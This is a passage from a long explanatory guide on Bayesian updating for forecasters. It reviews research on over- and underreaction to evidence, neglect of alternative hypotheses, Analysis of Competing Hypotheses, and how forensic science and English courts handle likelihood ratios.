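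A second experiment with 500 people added more decks, giving the green deck a prior of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The error changed sign at 68%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Base-rate neglect was modest, with a weight on the prior of 0.94 to 0.98, and appeared only when the evidence was strong.

The researchers' explanation is that people can tell which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shift their estimate of its strength toward a moderate value. As a result, they overestimate the strength of weak evidence and underestimate the strength of strong evidence. This fits the finding that errors were larger among people who scored lower on a short reasoning test, and larger early in the experiment than later. The explanation assumes that people pay attention to the evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that people may ignore very weak evidence altogether.

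Small errors on weak evidence can build up. With a base rate of 10% and ten independent items of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the correct posterior is 41%. A forecaster who updates on each item separately, and overreacts as much as the fitted curve for the first experiment predicts, would treat each ratio as about 1.27 and end up at 55%. People also seem to seek out weak evidence. In another part of the experiment, which Augenblick and colleagues describe in a 2023 version of the paper, participants could buy cards before guessing, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

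Card decks are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans for the probability that a team would win a game as shots went in or missed. They compared the answers with estimates from a calculator based on the results of past games. Fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets late in the fourth, which are strong evidence. The change from overreaction to underreaction came in the third quarter.

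We can check how well people update in real markets even though nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. If someone updates correctly, the squared changes in their probability should on average add up to their initial uncertainty, which is p × (1 − p) for a starting probability p. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, receives a signal that is right 70% of the time, and then learns the outcome. If they move correctly to 70% or 30%, the squared changes average 0.04 for the first move and 0.21 for the last, for a total of 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5. If they move to 80% or 20%, the average total is 0.31, because both the first move and the reversal when the signal is wrong are larger. If they move only to 60% or 40%, it is 0.23.

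Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to about 260,000 sporting events on a betting market and to roughly 20 years of option prices on the S&P 500 share index. Far from the end of a game or the expiry of an option, when most news is weak, probabilities moved too much for the amount of uncertainty being resolved. Close to the end, they moved too little. For the options, the excess movement disappeared about two weeks before expiry. This evidence is less direct than that from the experiments, because option prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, and time remaining only approximates the strength of the news. But it suggests that people with money at stake make the same mistake.

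It is less clear whether this pattern holds everywhere. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) propose that people start from their experience of how much evidence usually matters and adjust only for the features they notice. In their model, a person who overlooks one relevant feature will overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, but a person who overlooks several may overreact to both. They report experiments that support the model. Evidence about politics or technology has many relevant features, so forecasters can't assume that they will always underreact to strong evidence.

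### Confidence in the starting point

People feel surer of a base rate drawn from counted cases than of a guess, and this affects how far they move from it. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed people grids of 100 black and white squares, in which each white square stood for a successful project. A computer picked one square at random, so the proportion of white squares was the prior probability of success. Participants saw some grids for a quarter of a second and others for up to 30 seconds, long enough to count the squares. They then learned the result of a test of the chosen project, which was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

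People who had time to count were more confident in the prior, gave it more weight, gave the test less weight and fell further short of the correct answer. Confidence should make no difference here so long as the average prior is the same. Suppose someone thinks a grid is equally likely to have 30 or 70 white squares, and the 80% test is positive. With 30 white squares the posterior would be 63%, and with 70 it would be 90%. The positive result makes 70 white squares more likely than 30, and the correctly weighted average of the two posteriors is exactly 80%, the same as for someone who knew there were 50 white squares.

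Everyone in the experiment saw the brief grids first, so practice or boredom may have contributed to the difference. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment where people who overestimated the accuracy of their own beliefs changed those beliefs less in response to new information.

Confidence in a base rate should matter when the new evidence is about the rate itself. If one of two past projects succeeded and three more comparable projects then succeed, the success rate rises from 50% to 80%. If 100 of 200 succeeded, the same three successes raise it only to 51%. A forecaster who has counted 200 cases is right to resist changing the base rate because of three more, but that is no reason to resist adjusting the estimate for a site survey or test result that concerns only the current project.

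### Small updates in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are closer to real work than laboratory problems, which supply all the numbers and last a few minutes. In tournaments, people predict events over months and find their own evidence. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) analysed a four-year tournament with more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to reaffirm their initial forecasts or make rare, large changes.

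In the study, forecasters who made small changes did better because their initial forecasts were better, so they had less to correct later. The study doesn't show that forecasters should make every update smaller, and one who starts with a bad estimate will stay wrong for longer by moving in small steps. Forecasters who updated frequently looked at more information and improved over time.

Small steps make sense for most news. A forecast of 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the squared changes until the question closes, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should add up to 0.09 on average. A single revision from 10% to 40% reaches that total, as do a hundred revisions of three points. Forecasters who often swing by 30 points on questions like this are almost certainly overreacting. But 0.09 is only an average, and a question that turns out "yes" requires far more movement.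 A large jump is correct when decisive news arrives.

Frequent updating can erode the influence of the base rate if the forecaster underweights the prior a little each time. Each posterior becomes the next prior, so a weight of 0.9 on the prior at every update would leave the original base rate with a weight of only about 0.35 after ten updates. One remedy is to occasionally start again from the base rate and add up all the evidence.

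### When the adjustment is too small

The sizes of these errors determine whether a forecaster ends up too close to the base rate or too far from it. With a base rate of 5% and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, the correct posterior is 30%. The table shows the answers that different estimated weights would produce. The last row uses the curve and prior weight that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their second card experiment.

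| Weights taken from | Weight on evidence | Weight on prior | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Benjamin, all experiments | 0.20 | 0.60 | 21% |
| Benjamin, paid experiments | 0.38 | 0.43 | 38% |
| Benjamin, paid, evidence from a single draw | 0.86 | 0.43 | 63% |
| Augenblick and colleagues, second card experiment | 0.69 | 0.94 | 21% |

These illustrations are rough because Benjamin estimated the two weights on different sets of problems, and the lowest prior in the card experiment was 25%. Still, the published estimates differ on both the direction and the size of the error.

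People most reliably adjust too little when the starting probability is near 50%, where neglecting the prior makes little difference, and the evidence is strong or comes from a large sample. They also tend to adjust too little when they feel very sure of their starting estimate, or when they adjust from their own first guess and stop at the first answer that seems plausible. This pattern fails for weak evidence, to which people overreact, and often fails when the base rate is far from 50% and people have a striking fact about the case. A forecaster with a low base rate and many news stories about the case is in this last position.

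Telling people to adjust their estimates more is therefore a poor remedy. In a 1975 experiment by Donnell and DuCharme, which Benjamin also reviews, participants learned the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and their conservatism disappeared, mostly within the first ten. The researchers then gave them a new kind of problem, one that untrained people tend to get right, and their estimates were too extreme.

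## Neglecting the alternative hypothesis

In the urn and card experiments, researchers told participants what both urns or both decks contained, which gave them both halves of the likelihood ratio. Forecasters usually start with only the numerator, knowing that some fact is common when the outcome happens. They have to find out for themselves how common it is when the outcome doesn't happen, and many people never look. Psychologists call treating evidence as informative without knowing how probable it is under the alternative hypothesis pseudodiagnosticity.

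### The two-car task

The usual test is a short puzzle by Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan, which Feeney, Evans and Venn (2000) reprint in *A Rarity Heuristic for Hypothesis Testing*. Your sister owns either a car X or a car Y, and you can't remember which. You do remember that it does over 25 miles per gallon and has had no major mechanical problems in two years. You learn that 65% of X cars do over 25 miles per gallon, and you may ask for one more number:

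- the percentage of Y cars that do over 25 miles per gallon
- the percentage of X cars with no major problems in two years
- the percentage of Y cars with no major problems in two years

Only 28% of participants asked for the fuel figure for Y. Another 59% asked for more about X, and 13% asked about Y's mechanical record.

Y's fuel consumption is worth asking about because it completes a likelihood ratio. If 25% of Y cars do over 25 miles per gallon, the ratio is 65/25 = 2.6 and the evidence favours X, but if 90% do, the ratio is 65/90 = 0.72 and the evidence favours Y. Learning that X has a good mechanical record leaves the same gap, since Y's record might be better.

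Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo introduced the term "pseudodiagnosticity" in a 1979 study. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes how participants in that study worked on an imaginary archaeological problem. They knew which features were present and chose which percentages to see, with a very strong tendency to choose percentages about a single hypothesis. The 1979 team concluded that participants "actively chose irrelevant information".

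Medical training didn't seem to help much. Kern and Doherty (1982) asked 65 senior medical students to diagnose patients who had one of two fictitious diseases. In one problem the patient had a fever and a rash, the two diseases were equally common, and 84% of people with disease A had a rash. The students could peel one sticker off a table to reveal another percentage. Each student did two such problems, and 11 of the 65 chose the information that Bayes' theorem requires both times. The study reports that 83% did not choose it, which apparently counts anyone who missed at least once.

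### Why people ask about the same hypothesis

People seem to ask about whichever hypothesis currently looks more likely, whether or not the answer will confirm it. When Mynatt and colleagues gave a first percentage of 35% instead of 65%, most participants asked about the other hypothesis rather than X. Researchers had first attributed the focus on X to confirmation bias, reasoning that the first percentage makes people think about X and then look for evidence that would confirm it. But a question about X's mechanical record can easily turn up evidence against X.

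Doherty and colleagues favour the explanation that people don't see that a fact about Y bears on whether the car is an X. They contrast the two-car task with an experiment by Skov and Sherman, in which participants visited an imaginary planet and had to work out whether an invisible creature was a Glom or a Fizo. A list gave the percentage of each species with each feature. For example, 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos gurgle a lot, while 28% of Gloms and 32% of Fizos eat iron ore. Participants strongly preferred the questions that best separated the two species. Apparently, people can compare two percentages shown side by side, but they often don't look for the second when they are given only one.

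Another possibility is that people assume the two percentages add up to 100%. If you think 65% of X cars doing over 25 miles per gallon means that 35% of Y cars do, you have no reason to ask about Y cars. Doherty and colleagues tested this by showing 155 students a sample table with a note that its rows and columns didn't need to add up to 100%, and they didn't. The students then did a similar problem about which street a friend lived on, or one with a different story. The diagnostic percentage was chosen by 45 students, while 69 asked for more about the same hypothesis and 41 chose the remaining percentage. The diagnostic share was higher than in most of the team's studies, so the mistaken assumption may explain some of the effect, but not most of it.

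People may also have a reasonable idea of the missing percentage. Almost no ordinary cars can exceed 165 miles per hour, so someone who hears that 95% of X cars can do so has strong evidence for X without asking about Y. Nearly every car has a radio, so hearing that 95% of X cars have one gives them little evidence for X.

Feeney and colleagues tested whether people estimate the missing number. They gave 187 students four problems, about a car, a house, an engineer and a holiday villa. The first feature was either rare, such as a top speed over 165 miles per hour, or common, such as a top speed over 90. Either 10% or 80% of X cases had that feature.

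| First feature | Percentage given for X | Asked for the same feature in Y | Asked for more about X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 47% | 42% |
| Rare | 80% | 43% | 44% |
| Common | 10% | 41% | 46% |
| Common | 80% | 28% | 63% |

Students asked for more information about X less often when the first feature was rare. But the percentage they were given for X had little effect in the rare condition. If only 10% of X cars can exceed 165 miles per hour, Y cars probably have a similar rate and there is less reason to ask about them, yet students asked about Y slightly more often than when the figure was 80%. When the feature was common, the percentage shifted students' choices in the direction that careful estimation predicts, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Feeney and colleagues concluded that people mostly follow a fixed rule of asking about rare features. The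 rule works well when the feature is rare for the cars in question, but in a second experiment students still followed it when both models were sports cars, for which a high top speed is not unusual.

### Whether asking about X is a mistake

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the usual answer to the puzzle is wrong. Someone who knows nothing about a percentage can still treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which makes its average 50%. In the two-car task, the fuel figure for X then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3. With equal priors, this makes the probability of X 57% before you ask for anything else.

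The best question is then the one that most improves your chance of picking the right car. If you ask about X's mechanical record and learn that a share c of X cars had no major problems, both figures for Y are still unknown. Taking each as 0.5, the odds of X are 0.65 × c / (0.5 × 0.5), or 2.6c. If c is 10%, the odds fall to 0.26 and the probability of Y rises to 79%. If you instead ask about Y's fuel consumption and learn that a share r of Y cars do over 25 miles per gallon, the unknown mechanical records cancel, leaving odds of 0.65 / r. Even if every Y car does over 25 miles per gallon, the probability of Y reaches only 61%.

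A bad answer about X can therefore change your mind much more. Averaged over all the possible answers, asking about X raises the chance of picking the right car from 57% to 65%, while either question about Y raises it to 62%. Asking about Y is better when the first percentage is below 50%. Crupi and colleagues point out that 57% of participants asked about Y when the first percentage was 35%.

The advantage nearly disappears if the person wants an accurate probability instead of a correct pick. Under the same assumptions, asking about X's mechanical record reduces the expected squared error of the forecast by 0.025, and asking about Y's fuel consumption reduces it by 0.023.

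A 2010 analysis defended the original verdict using probability intervals, which avoid assigning a single value to an unknown percentage. In the car example, if Y's fuel figure could be anything from 0 to 100%, the probability of X based on fuel consumption alone is between 39% and 100%. Learning Y's fuel figure narrows this to a single number. If you instead learn that 80% of X cars have had no major problems, and use both facts about your sister's car, two figures for Y are missing and the interval widens to between 34% and 100%. The 2010 analysis likewise found that the popular choices increase uncertainty about the hypothesis.

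The two analyses differ in how they handle complete ignorance, which forecasters rarely face. Someone who believes that about 80% of comparable cars do over 25 miles per gallon should use 80% for the missing figure. The likelihood ratio is then 0.65 / 0.80 = 0.81, so the evidence slightly favours Y before you ask for more information.

Under plausible assumptions, each of the three questions has some value, so the charge that people choose worthless information is wrong. Crupi and colleagues add that this doesn't prove people rational. Someone who asks about the hypothesis that looks more likely would make the same choices without any calculation.

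Their reasoning also weakens some of the other evidence. In one experiment by Doherty and colleagues, 62 students knew that a creature was a Glom and had to choose four percentages that would convince a sceptical colleague. They could see all the numbers:

| Feature of the creature | Gloms | Fizos |
|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 35% |
| Second | 92% | 68% |
| Third | 41% | 7% |
| Fourth | 75% | 68% |

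More than half the students chose no complete pair. The most common selection was the 7% for Fizos and the three highest percentages for Gloms, which doesn't let the colleague calculate any ratio. But a colleague who filled each gap with 50% would get odds of about 34:1 for a Glom, compared with 14:1 from the two most diagnostic pairs. This selection was persuasive but misleading, since the full table gives odds of 21:1 if the features are independent.

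The evidence of neglect is better when people have the second percentage, or know that they could have it, and still leave it out. Crupi and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff in which participants judged which facts were relevant to whether a guest at a party was a professor. Only professors and business executives attended the party, and the guest belonged to the Bear's Club. Depending on the wording, between 34.5% and 78% of participants recognized that the percentage of executives who belonged to the club was relevant.

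### When people use the alternative

*Pseudodiagnosticity in judgment under uncertainty* (Ofir, 1988) tested this by giving people the false-alarm rate (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false). People used it when the base rate was low and the evidence was very probable under the hypothesis. Ofir's explanation is that those two numbers pointed in opposite directions, and the false-alarm rate helped to settle the conflict. When the base rate was high too, both numbers seemed to support the hypothesis and people ignored the false-alarm rate. Someone who makes this mistake with a base rate of 80% will probably raise the forecast even for evidence that is 90% probable whether or not the hypothesis is true, which should leave the forecast unchanged.

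In *Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis*, McKenzie (1998) found that how people learn about two hypotheses also matters. Participants learned to recognize two fictitious illnesses, puneria and zymosis, from lists of 16 symptoms. One group studied puneria patients alongside zymosis patients, while the other learned about each illness separately, by comparing people who had it with people who didn't. McKenzie then told both groups that every new patient had exactly one of the two illnesses.

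Some symptoms occurred in 85% of patients with either illness, so their likelihood ratio was 1. Of the 25 people who had learned about the illnesses separately, 13 usually said that such a symptom made them more confident in the illness they were asked about, compared with 5 of the 24 who had learned about them together. The separate learners also saw one patient with the typical symptoms of both illnesses and another with the typical symptoms of neither. Each patient was equally likely to have either illness, but 44% of the separate learners would have treated the first for the illness in question and none the second.

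Professionals often learn the way McKenzie's second group did. Doherty and colleagues quote the psychologist Robyn Dawes on clinicians who claim they can identify child abusers because they have worked with hundreds of them. To learn to tell abusers from non-abusers, these clinicians would also need experience with people who seem to be abusers but aren't. Similarly, a historian who has studied only countries that had coups would need to study countries that showed the same warning signs but had no coup.

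In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, Fernbach and colleagues tested medical professionals on psychopathology and undergraduates on other topics. People neglected alternative causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect back to its cause. For example, people asked how likely a depressed person is to sleep badly think about depression and may forget other causes of bad sleep, such as noisy neighbours. They do think of those causes when asked how likely it is that someone who sleeps badly is depressed.

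That seems to conflict with Kern and Doherty's finding that medical students didn't ask about the other disease even when making a diagnosis. But the students had to choose a statistic instead of judging a probability. Thinking of other explanations and knowing which number would test them may be separate skills.

### Estimating the denominator first

One remedy is to estimate the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false before estimating its probability if the hypothesis is true. The support for this is indirect. McKenzie lists several methods that made people consider the alternative in earlier studies, including showing them both probabilities, mentioning both hypotheses in the question, asking them why the alternative might be true, and telling them to consider it. Each method draws attention to the alternative just before or during the judgment, as estimating the probability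 under the alternative first also does.

Experience alone is a less reliable way to learn to choose diagnostic information. In a 1981 experiment that Doherty and colleagues describe, participants learned to do so only if they found out that their conclusion was wrong and then saw a complete pair of percentages.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that a company will be sold within a year, and 10% of comparable companies are sold in that time. The company's finance chief resigns without explanation, and newspapers recall several famous sales that began the same way. In records for 1,000 comparable companies, the finance chief resigned at 18 of the 100 that were sold and at 144 of the 900 that weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.18 / 0.16, or about 1.1, so the resignation raises the probability of a sale from 10% to about 11%.

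A forecaster who remembers only the famous sales might guess that such resignations happen at just 3% of other companies. The ratio would then be 6 and the probability 40%. The numerator is 18% in both calculations, but it does not determine the strength of the evidence by itself. A resignation would be fairly strong evidence for a sale if the rate at other companies were 2%, and evidence against a sale if it were 30%.

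Few forecasters will have records this good, but estimating even a rough denominator requires them to consider how often finance chiefs resign for other reasons. Ambiguous moves by AI companies need the same check. If "not sold" includes several very different outcomes, the denominator is an average over them.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to make intelligence analysts consider alternatives. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he says that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right and check whether the evidence supports it. Much of it does, but that evidence often fits other answers just as well.

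The procedure has eight steps. Analysts list the possible hypotheses, then the evidence and arguments for and against each. They put the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Next they refine the matrix by rewording hypotheses and deleting evidence that doesn't help distinguish between them. They draw tentative conclusions, mainly by trying to disprove hypotheses, and check how much those conclusions depend on a few critical items. They then report how likely all the hypotheses are and name future events that would show that the situation is changing.

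Heuer considers the matrix perhaps the most important step. Analysts fill it in one row at a time, asking how a single piece of evidence fits every hypothesis. His medical example is a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. Another example is an invented matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement about retaliation has no diagnostic value there, because he might make a false promise or an empty threat. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do have diagnostic value, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning an attack. Heuer also tells analysts to record what they would expect to see but don't, such as military preparations that an adversary hasn't made.

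Analysts rank the hypotheses mainly by their minuses, the marks for evidence inconsistent with a hypothesis. The one with the fewest is probably the most likely. Heuer calls this only a rough ranking, and it can be badly wrong. Suppose three independent items each have probability 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under another. An analyst could reasonably mark all three as consistent with both hypotheses and delete them, but together they multiply the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 8. Heuer does suggest that analysts may sometimes fill the cells with probabilities, by asking how likely they would be to see the evidence if each hypothesis were true. The ratio of two cells in the same row is then a likelihood ratio.

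Tests of the full procedure have been disappointing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, reported a randomized experiment with fifty intelligence analysts, half of whom received training in ACH. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. However, 80% of the untrained analysts drew up something similar to an ACH matrix themselves, so the experiment did not simply compare people with a matrix to people without one.

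Maegherman, Ask and colleagues tested the method on 191 law students in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*. The students learned either about ACH or about biases in general, read a case with a main suspect, and chose 6 of 24 questions to ask. Both groups mostly chose questions that could help to clear the suspect, and their ratings of the suspect's guilt did not differ. There was little confirmation bias for ACH to remove, and only about a third of the students who learned about ACH said they had used the matrix. In another experiment, the version that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence analysts had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias.

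These trials tested the whole method, so they don't show whether comparing hypotheses one row at a time helps by itself. In the experiment with fifty analysts, those trained in ACH were also less likely to use relevant base rates. Heuer's matrix has no row for the base rate unless the analyst adds one. A forecaster can fix this by writing the prior odds above the columns and a probability in each cell, then, if the items are independent, multiplying down the columns instead of counting minuses.

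## Putting numbers on qualitative evidence

An analyst who fills in Heuer's matrix with probabilities needs a way to estimate them. Suppose the question is whether a coalition government will fall within a year. Of 25 comparable governments, 4 fell within a year, so the base rate is 16%. Then the leader of the junior party resigns. There are no published error rates for resignations as there are for screening tests, so the analyst must find a likelihood ratio some other way.

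### Judging the ratio directly

The quickest way to estimate the likelihood ratio is to ask how many times more probable the resignation is if the government will fall than if it will survive. A forecaster who answers "about four" multiplies prior odds of 4:21 by 4, which raises the probability of a fall from 16% to 43%. The forecaster needs only the ratio, which helps when neither probability is easy to estimate on its own. But the ratio doesn't show whether the forecaster considered governments that survived, and a critic can't tell which of the two probabilities to dispute.

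Forecasters can also easily estimate how likely the government is to fall now that the leader has resigned, instead of the likelihood ratio. Forensic scientists call this mistake transposing the conditional. That probability already includes the base rate, so treating it as a likelihood ratio and multiplying it by the prior odds counts the base rate twice.

### Judging the two probabilities

A slower way is to estimate the probability of the resignation twice, first supposing that the government falls and then supposing that it survives. Estimates of 1/2 and 1/7 give a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and a posterior of 40%.

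According to the essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, the hard part of updating is supposing that each hypothesis is true, even an unlikely one, and working out what else would follow. This is easy when the hypothesis is that a patient has a disease, but hard when it is somebody else's theory of how AI will develop. The essay also warns against using numbers before there is a concrete explanation to test. A detective who can't imagine how a suspect could have committed the murder can't say how probable a clue would be if that suspect did it.

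People who understand both hypotheses may still struggle to name a number. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues describe a method in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty in the assessment of a likelihood ratio* that uses two lotteries with the same prize. One pays out with a known probability, and the other pays out if it rains tomorrow. You adjust the known probability until you don't care which ticket you hold, and the number you reach is your probability of rain. To get a likelihood, such as the probability that a leader resigns given that the government falls, a forecaster could make the second ticket pay out if the leader resigns and cancel both tickets unless the government falls.

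The 2015 guideline for expert reports from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) allows probabilities based only on an expert's knowledge. The expert must give a number between 0 and 1 instead of a word such as "rare", and must be able to justify it. ENFSI also suggests trying other values to see how much the likelihood ratio changes. The denominator usually matters most because it is small. If the forecaster thinks leaders resign in 1 in 20 surviving governments instead of 1 in 7, the ratio rises from 3.5 to 10 and the posterior from 40% to 66%.

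### Counting past cases

The forecaster may also be able to estimate the likelihood ratio from the 25 governments used for the base rate, as with the company records in the example of the finance chief who resigned. The forecaster checks whether the junior party's leader resigned in each case. If this happened in 2 of the 4 governments that fell and 3 of the 21 that survived, the ratio is (2/4) / (3/21), or 3.5.

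With counts this small, a single case can change the ratio a lot. One more resignation among the governments that fell would raise it to 5.25, and one fewer would lower it to 1.75. If no leader had resigned in any of the 21 surviving governments, the ratio would be infinite, which 21 cases are too few to justify. A common fix is to add half a case to each of the four counts, which would make the ratio (2.5/5) / (0.5/22) = 22 instead of infinite.

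Someone also has to decide how to classify past cases, such as whether a leader who retired on a date announced long before counts as having resigned. It's best to settle this before looking at the cases. A resignation that followed the government's fall doesn't count, because the forecaster is using resignations to predict the fall. Ideally, the person who classifies the resignations doesn't know which governments fell.

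### Choosing from a verbal scale

Another approach is to pick a phrase such as "moderate support" and use the ratio that goes with it. Forensic laboratories use such scales in the opposite direction, working out the ratio and then looking up the phrase. The table compares ENFSI's illustrative scale with one in the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026).

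| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support for the first hypothesis | ENFSI: alternative wording | Forensic Science Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak | Slightly more probable | No more probable (up to 3), slightly more probable (3 to 10) |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | More probable | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Much more probable | Very much more probable |
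| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | Far more probable | No phrase given |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable | No phrase given |

The phrase "much more probable" covers ratios ten times as large on one scale as on the other. A ratio of 50 is "strong" evidence on the scale that Kass and Raftery took from Jeffreys but only "moderate" on ENFSI's. ENFSI also warns that readers may take "weak support" for a hypothesis as support for the alternative.

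The Forensic Science Regulator considers it illogical to calculate a ratio back from a phrase. The result would also be very imprecise. If the coalition's base rate is 16%, "moderate" evidence on the ENFSI scale could give a posterior anywhere from 66% to 95%, and "weak" evidence could give one from 28% to 66%. Many ratios in political forecasting probably fall within that lowest band, so these scales are too coarse for forecasters. A forecasting team can instead define its own phrases and tie each to one ratio, such as 1.5, 3 or 10. Its members are then judging ratios directly but choosing from a few set values, which makes their judgments easier to compare.

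### Ratios without data in court

The English appeal case R v T (2010) was about whether experts should calculate ratios at all when their data are poor. A jury had convicted T of murder partly because of shoe marks at the scene. An expert from the Forensic Science Service (FSS) had compared them with Nike trainers found at T's house. The blog post *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012) sets out his reasoning. He took a match to be almost certain if T's trainers had made the marks, and estimated its probability if other shoes had:

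| Feature | Basis for the estimate | Probability if other shoes made the marks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole pattern | Share of shoes in an FSS database | 1/5 | 5 |
| Size | 3% in another database, raised to allow for uncertainty | 1/10 | 10 |
| Wear | The expert's own estimate | 1/2 | 2 |
| Damage | The expert's own estimate | 1 | 1 |

The ratios multiply to 100. The expert looked this up in an FSS table and told the jury that there was "moderate" scientific support for the view that T's trainers had made the marks. He did not mention the calculation in his reports or his testimony.

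The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, agree with the court that the expert should have disclosed his reasoning. Under cross-examination, the expert had also said that about 786,000 pairs with that sole were distributed from 1996 to 2006, and that about 300 million pairs of sports shoes were sold in Britain over seven years. The periods don't match, but these figures suggest that fewer than 1 pair in 300 had the pattern. The likelihood ratio for the pattern alone would then be over 300 instead of 5.

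The court also said that experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. It preferred the statement that T's shoes "could have made" the marks. Redmayne and colleagues object that this leaves open whether any other shoe made them, and that jurors may hear it as "probably did". They point to the earlier appeal of Barry George, whose conviction for shooting the television presenter Jill Dando had rested partly on a particle of gunshot residue in his pocket. Finding the particle turned out to be equally likely whether or not he had fired the gun, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1, but the appeal court thought the jury might well have given it more weight.

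The court also complained that the FSS database held only 8,122 shoes, when people in Britain buy 42 million pairs a year. Redmayne and colleagues reply that opinion polls sample about 1,000 voters from tens of millions. They think the choice of reference class matters more than sample size. The database contained shoes from people suspected of crimes, whose taste in trainers may differ from the general public's, so it may have been a better comparison than national sales.

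In *Dlugosz, R. v* (2013), a later case on mixed DNA samples, the Court of Appeal read R v T more narrowly. It held that experts can give an opinion without statistics if their experience is a reliable enough basis and the jury knows that the opinion has no statistical basis. One expert had called finding all 20 components of a defendant's DNA in a mixture "rare", and a second had called it "somewhat unusual". The second had published simulations of three-person mixtures in which someone who hadn't contributed matched completely about 1 time in 6,500, though another expert understood that these simulations did not use the very small DNA samples at issue.

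The Forensic Science Regulator now matches the precision of a ratio to the data behind it. An expert with a good dataset reports a number, while one with limited data gives an order of magnitude and a phrase. If the probabilities come only from experience, the expert uses words alone. An expert who combines several kinds of data must follow the rule for the least precise kind. Since the wear estimate in R v T came from judgment, the expert in that case would apparently have to use words alone.

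### A single figure or a range

Forensic statisticians disagree about whether experts should report one ratio or a range. Taroni and colleagues argue that a probability measures one person's uncertainty and that the lottery comparison gives a single number. They see no unknown true ratio that an expert could put an interval around. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) replies that these positions are choices or opinions, not logic, and that a number alone hides how reliable the evidence is. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that Bayesian decision theory does not support passing an expert's ratio to someone else. They suggest showing how the ratio changes under different sets of assumptions, which they call a "lattice of assumptions".

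A single update needs only one likelihood ratio, even when the forecaster is unsure of the probabilities behind it. Suppose the probability of the resignation is 1/2 if the government falls. The forecaster isn't sure how often leaders resign when the government survives, and thinks 5% and 25% are equally likely. The ratio is 10 at the lower rate and 2 at the higher one. The forecaster should average the two rates, which gives a denominator of 15% and a ratio of 3.3. Averaging the two ratios instead would give 6, which is too high.

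The range of 2 to 10 is still worth recording because it shows that a few hours spent checking past governments could change the forecast a lot, and that another careful forecaster might reasonably use a very different ratio.

### Recovering the ratio from conditional forecasts

A forecaster can also get a ratio from two ordinary forecasts, the probability of the outcome and its probability if some event happens. Let H be the outcome and E the event. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds of H given E equal the likelihood ratio times the unconditional odds of H. Dividing both sides by the unconditional odds gives

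**likelihood ratio = odds of H given E / unconditional odds of H**

Suppose that before the resignation, the forecaster gave the coalition a 16% chance of falling within a year, and a 40% chance if the junior party's leader resigned in the next three months. The odds are 4:21 and 2:3, so the likelihood ratio for the resignation is (2/3) / (4/21) = 3.5.

The forecaster should then check that these numbers fit together. Suppose the forecaster thinks the leader has a 20% chance of resigning, and the government has a 10% chance of falling if the leader stays. The weighted average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 8% + 8% = 16%, which matches the unconditional forecast. If the leader stays, the ratio is (1/9) / (4/21), or about 0.58.

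Dividing the odds given a resignation by the odds given no resignation would be a mistake. The result, (2/3) / (1/9) = 6, is the change from knowing that the leader stayed to knowing that the leader resigned, but the forecaster started from 16%, which already allows for a one-in-five chance of resignation.

People's forecasts often fail this check. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay by a forecaster at the prediction platform Metaculus about joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, describes an expert who puts an outcome at 10%. The expert then considers how a related event would affect the outcome, and the average of the forecasts with and without the event comes to 13%. The essay treats the gap as useful information, since thinking about the event changed the expert's mind. But the expert has to choose one of the two figures before calculating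 a likelihood ratio, because the ratio is about a third larger with 10% than with 13%.

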